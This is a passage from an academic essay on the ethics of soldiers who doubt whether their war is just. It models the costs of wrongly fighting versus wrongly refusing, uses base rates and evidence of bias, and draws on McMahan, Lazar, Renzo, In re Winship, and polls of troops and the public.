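Statisticians call the two kinds of error false positives and false negatives. If the soldier is testing for injustice, wrongly refusing to fight is a false positive and wrongly fighting is a false negative. Courts face a similar choice when they decide how much proof to require.

Justice John Marshall Harlan explained the connection in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found it more likely than not that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required no more than that for juveniles, but the judge acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Court ruled that the Constitution required the higher standard.

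Harlan reasoned that a court can never be certain about a disputed past event and can only form a belief about what probably happened. The standard of proof sets how confident the court must be. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones. He concluded that the standard should reflect how bad each error is for society. In a civil suit over money, a mistake for either side is about equally serious, so "more likely than not" makes sense. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

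This is the threshold from the last section, although Harlan did not give it a number. He quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had said that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of a belief. The choice of standard still mattered to the boy, who lost under one and would probably have won under the other on the same evidence. Likewise, two soldiers who agree about all the evidence for a war can reach opposite decisions about fighting in it if they apply different standards.

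Both sides can use the comparison with criminal trials, so it does not settle how much proof a soldier should need. A defender of deference may say that refusing amounts to convicting the government of starting an unjust war, so the soldier should need strong proof before refusing. A defender of refusal may reply that fighting amounts to condemning the people on the other side to death, so the war's supporters should have to prove their case. The second comparison seems closer, since the soldier would be killing people rather than criticising officials. But refusing to fight in a just war might leave a whole population without protection, which acquitting a guilty person does not usually do. The very high standard of proof for criminal convictions therefore cannot simply carry over to war.

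*Winship* is more useful on how to sort cases into types. New York argued that juvenile hearings were not criminal trials and were meant to help the child. The U.S. Supreme Court disregarded the label and considered what the boy could lose. A soldier with different policies for different types of war should likewise classify an operation by what it involves rather than by what his government calls it.

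### Severity, shared errors and the effects of a known policy

The model treats every unjust war as equally bad, although some are far worse than others. This could matter a good deal, since the worst may also be the easiest to recognise. If the nine unjust wars that the soldier avoids in the first example are twice as bad as the average, the break-even point between judgment and deference doubles to 22.5. His 15% success rate would then understate the value of his judgment.

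The soldier may also not know q or p precisely. Lazar describes a talented soldier who knows that he would probably save some of his friends if he went to war with them. He also knows that the war may be unjust, which would make every killing equivalent to murder, but the facts are secret and he cannot estimate the probability. Many people would give somewhat more weight to the benefit they can estimate. The model cannot represent this preference, but it can show whether the decision depends on the missing number. For example, a soldier with R/W at 5 should prefer judgment to deference for any base rate above 40%.

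The calculation also covers one soldier at a time, so it cannot show whether soldiers make their mistakes separately or together. In an example from Lazar, a villain offers a choice between a coin and a die. If the coin lands heads, he kills two people, and if it lands tails, he kills nobody. Whatever the die shows, he kills one of them. On average one person dies either way, but with the coin both might die. Soldiers who share the same bad information are more like the coin, since they may all refuse the same just war. Lazar thinks people should be more averse to risk when the worst outcome is very bad, whereas the model uses only the average. Each refusal can also do more harm when many soldiers refuse at once, because there may be nobody left to replace them.

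The model holds the number of wars fixed, although governments may respond to the policy their soldiers follow. A government that expects refusals may start fewer unjust wars. Suppose this prevents 10 of the 60 unjust wars in the first example. Soldiers who judge case by case would then take part in 42.5 unjust wars instead of 51, and most of the unjust wars they avoided would be ones that never started. But a hostile neighbour may also be more willing to attack if it expects refusals, which would create more just defensive wars for soldiers to refuse by mistake. Either effect could matter more than how well soldiers distinguish just wars from unjust ones.

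### Can anyone put a price on killing?

Many philosophers would reject the model whatever numbers went into it, because it treats violating a person's right not to be killed as one harm to be weighed against others. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others. In the table above, when R is 20W, deference comes out ahead because it avoids 0.8 wrongful refusals, even though it adds 9 wrongful participations. A person killed in one of those nine wars could fairly ask why a benefit to strangers in another war made it acceptable to kill her.

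Lazar is a deontologist, so he thinks it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome. He agrees with part of this objection. He says deontologists should reject the usual argument for choosing whatever has the best expected result, which is that doing so works out best in the long run. This is a problem for anyone who judges a policy by its average results over many orders, since a good average doesn't help the victims of a particular mistake.

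But he argues that rights must still be weighed against other things when the facts are uncertain. Suppose that killing an innocent person and preserving a national park's beauty were incomparable, meaning that neither mattered more and they were not roughly equal. Then a small chance of killing someone would also be incomparable with saving the park. If it were comparable, one could gradually raise the chance until the two were roughly equal, which would show how a certain death ranked against the park. Most real choices carry some small risk of a serious wrong, so people would then be unable to make them rationally. A soldier who refused to compare killing innocent people with failing to protect them would have this problem whenever he had the slightest doubt about a war.

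W can differ from person to person. Lazar thinks a person has a special reason not to kill innocent people himself, beyond the general reason to want fewer of them killed. The soldier can include this reason in W, which may then be larger for him than for an official choosing a policy for the whole army. Lazar also thinks killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it seemed at the time that the victim was innocent. W would then be higher for a soldier who had strong evidence against the war than for one who had none.

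Some moral judgments do not fit on a single scale. In Lazar's three trolley cases, a person may divert a runaway trolley away from ten people even if it will kill two others. He may save his own son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But he may not save his son by diverting a trolley onto two people. On a single scale, saving the son would outweigh killing two, because saving him outweighs saving ten and saving ten outweighs killing two. Lazar's explanation is that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. The policy with the lowest expected cost may therefore be permissible without being the soldier's duty, particularly if following it would require a great sacrifice from him. But the third case suggests that avoiding even a great personal loss does not easily justify killing innocent people.

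Someone who still objects to adding up costs could adopt a rule of caution instead. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, defends one for living things whose moral status is unclear. He imagines Douglas, who cannot decide whether pigs matter enough morally to make killing them for food wrong. Douglas has plenty of other things to eat, but he kills a pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame, even if pigs turn out not to matter that much. His rule is that people who know they do not know whether a living thing has this moral status should not kill it, unless they believe something of substantial moral significance compels them to. He suggests a similar rule, "Don't Know, Don't Invade", for anyone unsure whether an invasion would do more harm than good, though he does not defend it in detail.

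Even this rule needs a threshold. Guerrero considers a woman who is 95% sure that trees have no significant moral status. If the rule were applied strictly, she would be blameworthy for using paper. He therefore discusses a version that applies only to people who are less than about 80% confident, and suggests a similar limit for drivers who might hit someone. He does not want to base the rule on expected value, because people seldom know the probabilities and values well enough. But any threshold still implies a ratio between how bad the two errors are. If a soldier may fight only when he is at least 80% confident that the war is just, he is in effect treating fighting in an unjust war as four times as bad as refusing to fight in a just one.

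With the invented numbers, this soldier would refuse every war in the first example, because even the wars he judges just have only a 43% chance of being just. In an invasion, he would serve if he judged the war just, because he could be about 96% confident of that, and refuse if he judged it unjust. Even then, Guerrero's exception might lead him to fight. Douglas's only reason to eat pork was that he preferred it, whereas a soldier whose country is under attack may reasonably believe that his duty to protect its people compels him to fight.

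## How often are soldiers ordered into unjust wars, and can they tell?

The 60% base rate is invented, and so are the soldier's chances of recognising an unjust war and of mistaking a just war for an unjust one. The choice between policies depends heavily on all three numbers. McMahan argues that governments order soldiers into unjust wars more often than into just ones, and that the soldiers rarely realise it.

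### Counting sides

McMahan's *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2007) argues that more sides must have fought unjustly than justly. McMahan shares Vitoria's view that no war is just on both sides. A war can be unjust on both sides, for example if two states fight over land that belongs to neither. Every other war has one just side and one unjust side. Those wars add equally to both totals, so the wars that are unjust on both sides make the unjust total larger.

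Suppose that every war has two sides, that a share u of wars are unjust on both, and that a share j are just on both. The share of sides that fight unjustly is then

1/2 + (u − j)/2.

The argument holds even if a few wars are just on both sides, as long as more are unjust on both, which McMahan thinks is obvious. For 60% of sides to be unjust, the share of wars that are unjust on both sides must exceed the share that are just on both by 20 percentage points. McMahan quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who believed that most wars had been "mere wickedness on both sides". If she was right and no war is just on both sides, more than 75% of sides are unjust.

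Someone might object that when both sides have unjust aims, each has a just cause because it is resisting the other's. McMahan replies that each should drop its own unjust aim rather than fight. If only one side dropped its aim, it could justly resist the other.

The result also depends on how "unjust" is defined. McMahan's *The Prevention of Unjust Wars* uses the term only for wars that lack a just cause. The broader definition used here also includes wars that have a just cause but do far more harm than good, so it can only raise the share of sides counted as unjust.

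### Counting soldiers

McMahan then applies his claim about sides to individual soldiers, and concludes that most past orders to fight were orders to fight in an unjust war. This doesn't follow unless the opposing armies were about the same size.

Suppose that in ten hypothetical wars, two are unjust on both sides and eight are unjust on one side. Twelve of the 20 sides, or 60%, are then unjust. If each unjust army has 100,000 soldiers and each just army has 200,000, only about 43% of the soldiers are fighting unjustly. If each just army has 50,000, the share is 75%. Large coalitions against a lone aggressor lower the share, while great powers attacking small neighbours raise it. Finding out which pattern is more common requires evidence about actual wars.

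The rate also varies by country. McMahan thinks a soldier in Norway takes a smaller moral risk by obeying than a soldier in the United States. He says much the same about Switzerland, because of its long record of neutrality. But he doubts that many states deserve their soldiers' trust, since governments often mislead their people about war, as American governments did over Vietnam and Iraq.

A soldier should therefore start from the record of governments like his own, though it isn't obvious which wars to include. An American could count all of his country's wars, only those since 1945, or only those fought far from home. Each choice could give a different base rate, and a narrower group leaves fewer wars from which to estimate it.

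### What the records show

The long-running Correlates of War project records who started past wars. It defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). The project's *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) has an entry for whether each state initiated the war, but not for whether it was right to do so, so the initiation entry cannot by itself show how often soldiers are ordered into unjust wars.

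If states that start wars always fought unjustly and the states they attack always fought justly, exactly half of the sides in two-state wars would be unjust, whatever the data contained. The share can reach 60% only if some attacked states also fight unjustly, for example if 95% of initiators and 25% of their targets are in the wrong. Data on who started each war cannot supply those percentages, which require a moral judgment about each war.

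Even establishing who started a war can be hard. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked the project's 95 wars between states against the project's own rules. They found that more than 30% needed correcting on at least one key point: whether the war existed, who took part, who initiated it or how it ended. A dataset of confrontations between states from the University of Alabama (2023) uses "Side A" for the state that initiated the first militarised event, together with the states that coordinated with it. If the confrontation began with a clash, however, Side A is the state with the lower country code, so the label doesn't show which state was the aggressor.

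Wars also change as they go on. Sarkees traces Vietnam from a civil war in 1960 to an internationalised civil war in 1961, when the United States became involved. It changed again in 1965, when the Americans began bombing North Vietnam. American soldiers sent there in 1962 and 1966 therefore joined different kinds of war, which may not have been started by the same side. The project also lists colonial and civil wars separately, so a count of wars between states leaves out many of the orders soldiers have received.

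Counting unjust wars is also difficult because the result depends on the standard of justice used. McMahan notes that in the nineteenth century, the law came to allow states to go to war for any reason. The UN Charter later made self-defence the only legal ground for a state to go to war on its own initiative. Anyone who counted by the law of the day would find hardly any illegal wars under the nineteenth-century rule and a great many under the Charter.

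A soldier learns little from hearing his government give a just cause for its war, because governments have routinely claimed to have one. *War Manifestos* (Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, 2018) studied documents from the late fifteenth century to the mid-twentieth in which sovereigns set out their legal reasons for going to war, and found many different "just causes".

The case for a figure above one half rests on McMahan's logic rather than on the records, and it concerns the share of sides that fight unjustly, not the share of soldiers ordered to do so. A base rate of 60% is plausible, for example, but 55% or 80% would be hard to rule out.

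### Why doubt is better evidence than confidence

McMahan advises soldiers to trust their doubts about a war more than their confidence in it, partly because people are biased towards their own side. He believes that the vast majority of people who fought in unjust wars thought those wars were just, and that at least as large a proportion of soldiers in just wars think the same of theirs. If nearly all soldiers believe their war is just whether or not it is, their belief is weak evidence that it is.

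McMahan gives several reasons why soldiers fighting an unjust war believe it is just. Their governments hide facts, invent evidence and bully the press. Soldiers also tend to see their government as the upholder of morality, and they find it hard to suspect themselves of a crime when they know their own motives are good. But they also know that enemy soldiers are just as convinced, and that both sides are unlikely to be right. McMahan asks why any soldier should assume that he is the one who is right.

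A soldier who decides that his war is unjust has overcome all of this. McMahan infers that the evidence against the war must have been unusually compelling, and that the best explanation for the soldier's decision is usually that the war is unjust.

On the shared numbers, when the soldier thinks a war is just, he is correct about 43% of the time, hardly better than the 40% chance he would give it if he knew nothing about the war. When he thinks a war is unjust, he is correct about 92% of the time, compared with the 60% chance he would give it if he knew nothing.

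Bias and the base rate contribute separately to this result. The soldier is 7.5 times as likely to judge a war unjust if it is unjust as if it is just. He is only about 1.15 times as likely to judge a war just if it is just as if it is unjust. These ratios measure how strong each opinion is as evidence, and they stay the same whatever the base rate. But the base rate affects how often each opinion turns out to be right:

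| Share of ordered wars that are unjust | How often he is right when he thinks the war just | How often he is right when he thinks it unjust |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 65% |
| 50% | 54% | 88% |
| 60% | 43% | 92% |
| 80% | 22% | 97% |

If fewer than about 28% of wars are unjust, the soldier is right more often when he thinks a war is just than when he thinks it is unjust. A soldier whose country has a record like Norway's could therefore accept everything McMahan says about bias and still trust his belief that a war is just more than his belief that one is unjust.

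A soldier's doubt is evidence that a war is unjust only if soldiers doubt unjust wars more often than just ones. Bias can make doubts rare without making this true, so McMahan must also claim that unjust wars give soldiers more reasons for doubt. A government may be unable to hide that the war is in a distant country, that this country poses no military threat, or that many civilians there support the forces resisting the invasion. A just war usually offers few such reasons, and few people on the just side want to look for them.

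McMahan's claim is plausible for wars of self-defence but, as he accepts, weaker for humanitarian interventions. A just intervention to stop a massacre may also take place in a distant country that threatens nobody abroad, so two of his three warning signs would be present. Only the attitude of the local population would then help the soldier tell whether the war is just.

Some doubts have little to do with the evidence. A soldier may dislike the president, believe enemy propaganda, or fear dying and welcome a reason to stay home. If these influences led him to reject 10% of just wars instead of 2%, his belief that a war is unjust would be right about 69% of the time at the 60% base rate.

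The soldier's 15% rate of recognising unjust wars may be too high or too low. McMahan says there is little evidence that more than a tiny minority of soldiers in unjust wars have thought them unjust. Suppose the soldier recognised only 3% of unjust wars and wrongly rejected 0.4% of just ones. His objections would be as reliable as before, because the ratio between the two rates is unchanged, but they would keep him out of fewer than 2 of the 60 unjust wars.

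Soldiers may be able to recognise unjust wars more often than they do. McMahan considers three explanations for why so few refuse to fight in them. Soldiers may think carefully about whether a war is just and reach the wrong conclusion, they may see that it is unjust but lack the courage to refuse, or they may not think about it much. He finds the last explanation the most convincing, partly because soldiers' memoirs seldom describe long moral deliberation. If he is right, soldiers could recognise more unjust wars by thinking harder about them.

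He may dismiss the second explanation too quickly. He argues that people would not bother to reflect unless they expected to act on their conclusions. But a soldier can begin to doubt a war without setting out to examine it, and then serve because he fears prison or does not want to abandon his friends. The number of refusals therefore probably understates how many soldiers recognise an unjust war, and finding out what the others think requires asking them.

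### What American troops in Iraq believed

*On a New Poll Of U.S. Soldiers During Their Service in Iraq* (Zogby, 2006) describes a survey that the polling firm Zogby International and Le Moyne College conducted among American troops in Iraq about their war. Between 18 January and 14 February 2006, interviewers spoke face to face with 944 service members at several locations, using random sampling. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. The pollsters kept the locations and the interviewers' identities secret for security reasons, which makes the sampling hard for outsiders to check.

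Eighty-five percent said the US mission was "to retaliate for Saddam's role in the 9-11 attacks", but Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, had no role in those attacks. Seventy-seven percent said a main or major reason for the war was to stop him from protecting al Qaeda in Iraq, and 93% said that removing weapons of mass destruction, the original public case for the invasion, was not a reason for the troops' presence.

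These answers support McMahan's view that soldiers can be badly wrong about the facts behind a war, even when they serve a democracy with a free press. The answers don't show how many troops thought the war was just. The wording about the attacks took Saddam's role for granted, and some troops may have been repeating what they had heard about the mission rather than giving their own view. A soldier could also believe Saddam was involved and still think invading Iraq was the wrong response.

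The poll became better known for another finding, that 72% of the troops thought the United States should leave Iraq within a year. The Sun Journal (2006) reported that 29% favored leaving immediately, 22% within six months, and 21% within six to twelve months, while 23% favored staying "as long as they are needed" and 5% were unsure. Brookings' *U.S. Exit From Iraq* (2006) doubted the 72% figure because other polls over the previous three years had found troops optimistic about the mission. It suggested that many respondents wanted to stay long enough to succeed but not indefinitely, and that the poll offered no answer matching this view.

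Even if the 72% figure is right, soldiers can want to leave a war without thinking it unjust. When Zogby's interviewers asked why some Americans at home favoured a rapid withdrawal, 37% of the troops said those Americans were unpatriotic, and only 16% cited opposition to pre-emptive war. Many of these soldiers apparently did not connect leaving Iraq with a moral objection to the invasion, so their wish to leave is weak evidence of how often soldiers can recognise an unjust war.

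### How the public judges soldiers on the unjust side

For *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of 750 American adults to judge soldiers in a war between two countries, Eastland and Westria. Each person read one of five invented news stories. In some, Eastland invaded without provocation, seized oil fields and killed 500 soldiers in an assault on a Westrian base. In others, Westria had invaded first, and Eastland made the same assault as part of a counterattack.

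Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes* reports that 62.8% of respondents said Eastland's soldiers had acted ethically when Eastland was defending itself, but only 22% said so when it was the aggressor. When Eastland invaded without provocation, 56.9% favoured imprisoning its soldiers merely for taking part, and 40.6% favoured executing them. Support for execution fell to 21.8% when the soldiers were unwilling conscripts.

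In two of the stories, Eastland's soldiers also massacred civilians. About half of the people who read the version with a just cause were willing to let the massacre go unpunished.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 150 people and a margin of error of about eight points. The difference between 62.8% and 22% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. In published replies, *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) warned against jumping to broad conclusions, and *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) argued that questions that led people to think about how they would want others to treat them might reveal very different views.

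The survey answers also seem confused. McMahan (2019), in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, points out that one person in eight thought Eastland's unprovoked aggression was justified. Although most people thought the defensive war was justified, more than a third of those who read about it did not say that its soldiers had acted ethically. In a follow-up survey, almost three quarters agreed that ethics "just don't apply" in war.

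McMahan also thinks the phrase "act ethically" blurs the difference between doing wrong and being to blame for it. Someone may think conscripts act wrongly in an unjust war but excuse them because they had little choice. The lower support for executing conscripts suggests that some respondents thought this way.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that most people regard orders as a full justification for fighting. It is much less helpful for deciding what a soldier in doubt should do, because the respondents knew who had attacked whom. In a real war, the soldiers and the public on each side usually believe they are defending themselves. If people are more willing to excuse a massacre when the cause is just, both sides are likely to claim that excuse, and at least one will be wrong.

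### When an invasion misleads

Foreign troops had invaded Eastland, which gave its defenders an obvious reason to think their war was just. In most wars, being invaded is a good sign that the defenders' cause is just. But a defensive war is unjust if the attack it resists is just, as the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel argued in a passage that McMahan quotes.

In a dispute over territory, each side may see the other as the invader, so seeing an invader does not help a soldier tell whether his own side is just. Until he considers the evidence about who owns the land, the chance that his side is unjust remains at the base rate of at least one half.

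An attack that prevents a worse one may also be just. McMahan imagines a state that is secretly preparing an unjust war. Its intended victim discovers the plan through spies, has little hope of stopping it peacefully, and attacks first because waiting would make defence harder and more destructive. The state that planned the war could give up its plans and offer guarantees, but it fights back. On McMahan's assumptions its defence is unjust, yet its soldiers see only an invasion. Their government denies the plan, and the attacker cannot publish its evidence without exposing its sources. McMahan thinks these soldiers may be fully excused for fighting.

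McMahan is harder on soldiers who resist a justified humanitarian intervention. He thinks that if their government's abuses are serious and notorious enough to bring in a foreign army, the soldiers almost certainly know about them and understand why the army has come. They should realise that fighting it protects a government that is abusing their fellow citizens. Some may still reasonably believe that the abuses were not bad enough to justify an invasion, and he excuses them to the extent that this belief is well founded.

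Before treating an invasion as proof that resistance is just, a soldier can therefore check whether the border is in dispute and whether his own government is committing atrocities. He can seldom check for secret war plans. If there is neither a border dispute nor atrocities by his government, a low figure such as the invented 5% is a sensible starting point.

Setting these invasions apart also raises the share of unjust orders among the rest. Suppose that 25 of the 100 invented orders are to resist an invasion of this kind, and that 5% of those are unjust. To keep the total number of unjust orders at 60, about 59 of the other 75 must be unjust, or 78%. A soldier whose country is not under attack should therefore begin with more suspicion than the overall base rate implies. With the same skill as before, he would be right only about 24% of the time when he judged such a war just.

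A war that begins as a just defence may become unjust. In Sagan and Valentino's story, Eastland's soldiers repel the invasion and then attack a base inside Westria. Most respondents accepted the counterattack, but *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* notes that some could have thought it unnecessary or disproportionate. When his government orders him across the border, a soldier who was right to defend his own territory has to consider again whether the fighting is just.

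## Which mistake is worse, fighting wrongly or refusing wrongly?

A soldier who has estimated how likely his war is to be unjust still has to decide which mistake to try harder to avoid. In a doubtful war far from home, fighting wrongly is probably worse. Refusing wrongly can be worse when his own country faces conquest and nobody can take his place.

### Killing and failing to save

McMahan starts from the common belief that it is usually worse to kill innocent people than to fail to save them. Someone who gives nothing to a hospital may let a patient die, but poisoning the patient would be far worse. Many people also think it is worse to harm someone intentionally than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. For example, a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing some neighbours will die, does less wrong than one who bombs the neighbours to terrify the city.

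The distinctions between killing and allowing death, and between intended and unintended deaths, both count against fighting. A soldier who refuses to fight in a just war may allow deaths he does not intend, while one who fights in an unjust war may intentionally kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. McMahan concludes that when the factual claims supporting a war seem no more likely to be true than false, the presumption is against fighting.

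McMahan warns against overstating this argument. Intentionally killing people one knows to be innocent is especially wrong, but this soldier would kill people he believes are not innocent. McMahan thinks killing them intentionally under that mistaken belief may still be worse than killing them as a side effect, but it is not as bad as killing them while knowing they are innocent.

This qualification helps a confident soldier more than a doubtful one. A soldier who thinks his war is as likely to be unjust as just cannot simply believe that the man he is aiming at has lost his right to life, because that man may be defending his own country against an unjust attack.

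Soldiers save people largely by killing others, so refusing to fight is also unlike refusing to throw a rope to a drowning man. As McMahan describes it, a soldier who wrongly refuses fails to kill attackers, who may then kill innocent people he could have protected. But McMahan also points out, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, that even a just war kills civilians who have done nothing to deserve it. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar thinks the same is true of many soldiers on the unjust side, who bear too little responsibility to lose their right to life. Counting only the lives the soldier could have saved therefore overstates the cost of a wrongful refusal, R, because he would have killed some innocent people in saving them.

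### If another soldier steps in

An army can usually replace a soldier who refuses to fight. If the replacement is just as effective, about the same number of people will die whatever the first soldier decides. It then seems that refusing is pointless and he may as well obey.

McMahan replies that this shows only that other things matter besides consequences. The soldier's reason not to kill an innocent person is about as strong even if someone else would have killed her anyway.

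Lichtenberg (2008), in *How to Judge Soldiers Whose Cause is Unjust*, discusses the extreme case of Drazen Erdemovic, a soldier in the Bosnian war who resisted an order to kill civilians at Srebrenica but obeyed when threatened with death. Refusing would have saved nobody, and he would have been killed too. The tribunal in The Hague still rejected duress as a defence. Lichtenberg thinks that if duress ever excuses killing, it does here. But Erdemovic needed an excuse only because what he did was wrong, even though others would have killed the same people if he had refused.

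McMahan also says that a soldier's reason to protect innocent people stays about as strong when a replacement is available. This is less convincing, because a lifeguard need not dive in if a colleague has already reached the swimmer. A poisoner, however, cannot defend himself by saying that someone else was ready to poison the victim. Replaceability therefore probably reduces R, the cost of wrongful refusal, more than W, the cost of wrongful participation.

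But it does not reduce R to zero. McMahan suggests that the real victim of a refusal may be the person who goes to war in the refuser's place. This matters more if the replacement is a reluctant conscript than a willing volunteer.

To see how replaceability affects the comparison, we can divide each cost into two parts:

- Kw is the wrong the soldier himself does by fighting in an unjust war, and Kr is the wrong he himself does by refusing a just one. Neither depends on whether someone replaces him.
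- Dw and Dr are the further harms to other people that each mistake causes if nobody replaces him.

If s is the chance that an equally effective soldier takes his place, then

W = Kw + (1 − s)Dw and R = Kr + (1 − s)Dr.

Suppose that Kw is 4 and Kr is 1, which reflects McMahan's view that killing is worse than failing to save. In a distant war, let Dw and Dr both be 10. In an invasion, let Dr be 50, because a defeat would be so much worse. All these numbers are invented. They give the following values of R/W:

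| Type of war | Replacement certain | 90% chance of replacement | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant war | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Invasion | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

If the soldier is certain to be replaced, only his own wrongdoing counts, and fighting wrongly is four times as bad as refusing wrongly in both wars. As replacement becomes less likely, the harm to other people counts for more. In the invasion, refusing wrongly becomes the worse mistake once the chance that nobody will replace him exceeds 7.5%. In the distant war, refusing wrongly is never the worse mistake, however unlikely replacement is.

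### When nobody can take his place

Some people and companies are hard to replace, such as a pilot with rare training, an interpreter, or the only supplier of a military AI system. If they refuse to take part in an unjust war, they may save lives that an ordinary soldier's refusal would not. Being hard to replace makes both fighting wrongly and refusing wrongly more serious, so it is not in itself a reason to obey. How much worse one mistake is than the other then depends more on what each side stands to lose.

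The cost of refusing also depends on when a soldier refuses. If he refuses before deployment, the army has time to find someone else, but if he stops in the middle of a battle, nobody may be able to fill the gap for hours, and his comrades may die. This cost arises whether or not the war is just, so it raises R and lowers W. In an unjust war, though, his stopping may save some of the people his unit is attacking. He may also be able to stop attacking without abandoning his comrades, for example by carrying the wounded to safety.

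A soldier in battle may have to shoot to stay alive. Lichtenberg points out that the enemy would often attack him even if he laid down his arms. A robber cannot claim self-defence against a victim who fights back, because the robber created the danger. But Lichtenberg thinks an ordinary soldier usually had so little to do with starting the war that he may sometimes be justified in defending his life, even if he is fighting on the unjust side.

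This defence applies better to a conscript than to a volunteer who could have refused before he deployed. If Lichtenberg is right, shooting back in an ambush may be much less wrong than agreeing to deploy. A soldier with doubts therefore has a strong reason to resolve them before he goes, when refusing also does the least harm to his comrades.

The argument from replacement is also less reliable when many soldiers may refuse. Suppose that an army can replace its first 1,000 refusers but will lose the war if one more soldier refuses. A soldier who does not know how many others will refuse might estimate a one in 10,000 chance that his refusal will decide the war. If 50,000 lives depend on the result, his refusal affects five lives on average.

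A decisive refusal could cause deaths by making a just war fail, or save lives by stopping an unjust one. McMahan thinks large numbers of soldiers are unlikely to refuse unless a war is grossly and obviously unjust or irresponsible. If so, a decisive refusal is more likely to stop an unjust war than to lose a just one, which raises the harm of fighting wrongly (W) more than the harm of refusing wrongly (R). This would not hold if the soldiers all refused because they believed the same false report about a just war.

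### The people he leaves unprotected

A soldier who refuses to fight may be doing something worse than failing to save people. A bodyguard who walks away when his client is attacked acts worse than a passer-by who doesn't step in. The bodyguard agreed to protect her, and she may have relied on him instead of making other arrangements. A volunteer soldier has a similar duty to his fellow citizens.

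Lazar argues that close relationships can also strengthen a duty to protect. He imagines a woman whose daughter is about to die in a meteor strike. She can divert the meteor, but it will then kill a stranger. Most people think she would be allowed to divert a meteor from five strangers onto one. Lazar thinks she should save her daughter rather than five strangers if she cannot save them all. He infers that her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons not to kill one stranger, so she should divert the meteor.

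To show how this reasoning works, he assigns weights that he admits are arbitrary:

| Outcome | Weight against it |
|---|---|
| Killing one stranger | 1,000 |
| Letting one stranger die | 210 |
| Letting five strangers die | 1,050 |
| Letting her daughter die | 1,100 |

On these weights, letting a stranger die is about a fifth as bad as killing one, but letting her own child die is slightly worse than killing a stranger. She still would not be justified in diverting the meteor onto two strangers, since killing both would weigh 2,000.

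War is harder to justify in this way than the meteor case, because soldiers kill many of their victims intentionally. Lazar accepts that even a parent may not intentionally kill one innocent person to save her child if saving the child depends on using the victim. According to Lazar's *A Reply to McMahan*, McMahan's central objection is that Lazar does not explain how special duties could outweigh the duty not to kill an innocent person intentionally. Without that explanation, the meteor case supports accepting some civilian deaths as side effects of defending one's family, but it does not show that a soldier may shoot innocent defenders of another country.

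Lazar's argument covers duties to family, friends and comrades. He does not try to show that people owe special duties to compatriots as such, but he thinks soldiers can act for a whole community by carrying out the duties its members owe to their own loved ones. A soldier who resists an invasion may be protecting thousands of other people's children as well as his own.

In a distant war, a soldier's family is usually safe at home, so the main special duty left is to his comrades. Soldiers take that duty seriously. Lazar cites a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa. Their main reason for carrying on was wanting to finish the job, followed by solidarity with the group and thoughts of home and loved ones. But soldiers in unjust wars have comrades too, and Lazar notes that the best way to protect loved ones is often to stop the war.

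How bad it is to refuse also depends on what would happen if the soldier's side lost. An invading army may kill, rape or expel civilians, or leave them to starve. If the soldier could have helped prevent that, failing to do so may be worse than killing a smaller number of people in an unjust war.

Renzo thinks people may be justified in killing to resist even an invader who wants only territory or control of the government, because they have a vital interest in deciding together how to live. He compares this to a parent who may, as a last resort, kill someone who violently prevents her from making important decisions with her family, such as how to raise their children. Renzo notes that Cécile Fabre and Anna Stilz allow killing in defence of political freedom only if losing it would probably lead to death or serious injury. On their view, refusing to resist a bloodless annexation may not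 be wrong.

Renzo also argues that disobedience does not in itself harm anyone, so the value of obedience cannot be weighed against innocent lives. R should therefore include the deaths and loss of freedom that a refusal causes, but not the defiance of the government itself, which Grotius did count.

### Victims who never accepted the authority

A supporter of obedience might say that any government makes mistakes, and that accepting some of them is part of living under one. Renzo considers how this would apply to a court that acts in good faith but convicts an innocent man. Arguably, the prison guard has a duty to hold him and the prisoner has a duty to accept the verdict. Both duties would come from the court's authority.

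The same reasoning does not work for an unjust war against another country. If state A mistakenly attacks state B, A's authority may give its soldiers a reason to obey, but it does not oblige the people of B to accept the harm. They do not live under A's government or benefit from its protection. Unlike the prisoner, who had a trial, they also had no hearing before A decided to attack.

The soldier therefore cannot reduce W by treating foreign deaths as an ordinary downside of having a government. His special duties to people at home may make it worse to abandon those people, but these duties do not make it less wrong to kill foreigners. In Lazar's example, the daughter's life carries extra weight, but the weight against killing the stranger stays at 1,000.

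Either mistake can harm foreigners or fellow citizens. If a soldier wrongly refuses to join a humanitarian intervention, the people he fails to protect are foreigners, who may be facing a massacre. An unjust war can also kill the soldier's fellow citizens, especially in a civil war. Living under the government that gave the order hardly obliges them to accept being killed by mistake.

Renzo acknowledges the foreign victims' claim but still thinks a soldier in doubt should obey a legitimate government acting in good faith. He points out that a government might order a war necessary to prevent the collapse of civilisation. If soldiers refused whenever they had some reason for doubt, the government could not rely on them to fight that war.

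But as Renzo also accepts, a government could order a war that would cause such a collapse, so the mere possibility of catastrophe favours neither policy. We would need to know which kind of catastrophe is more likely, and whether soldiers could recognise it in time.

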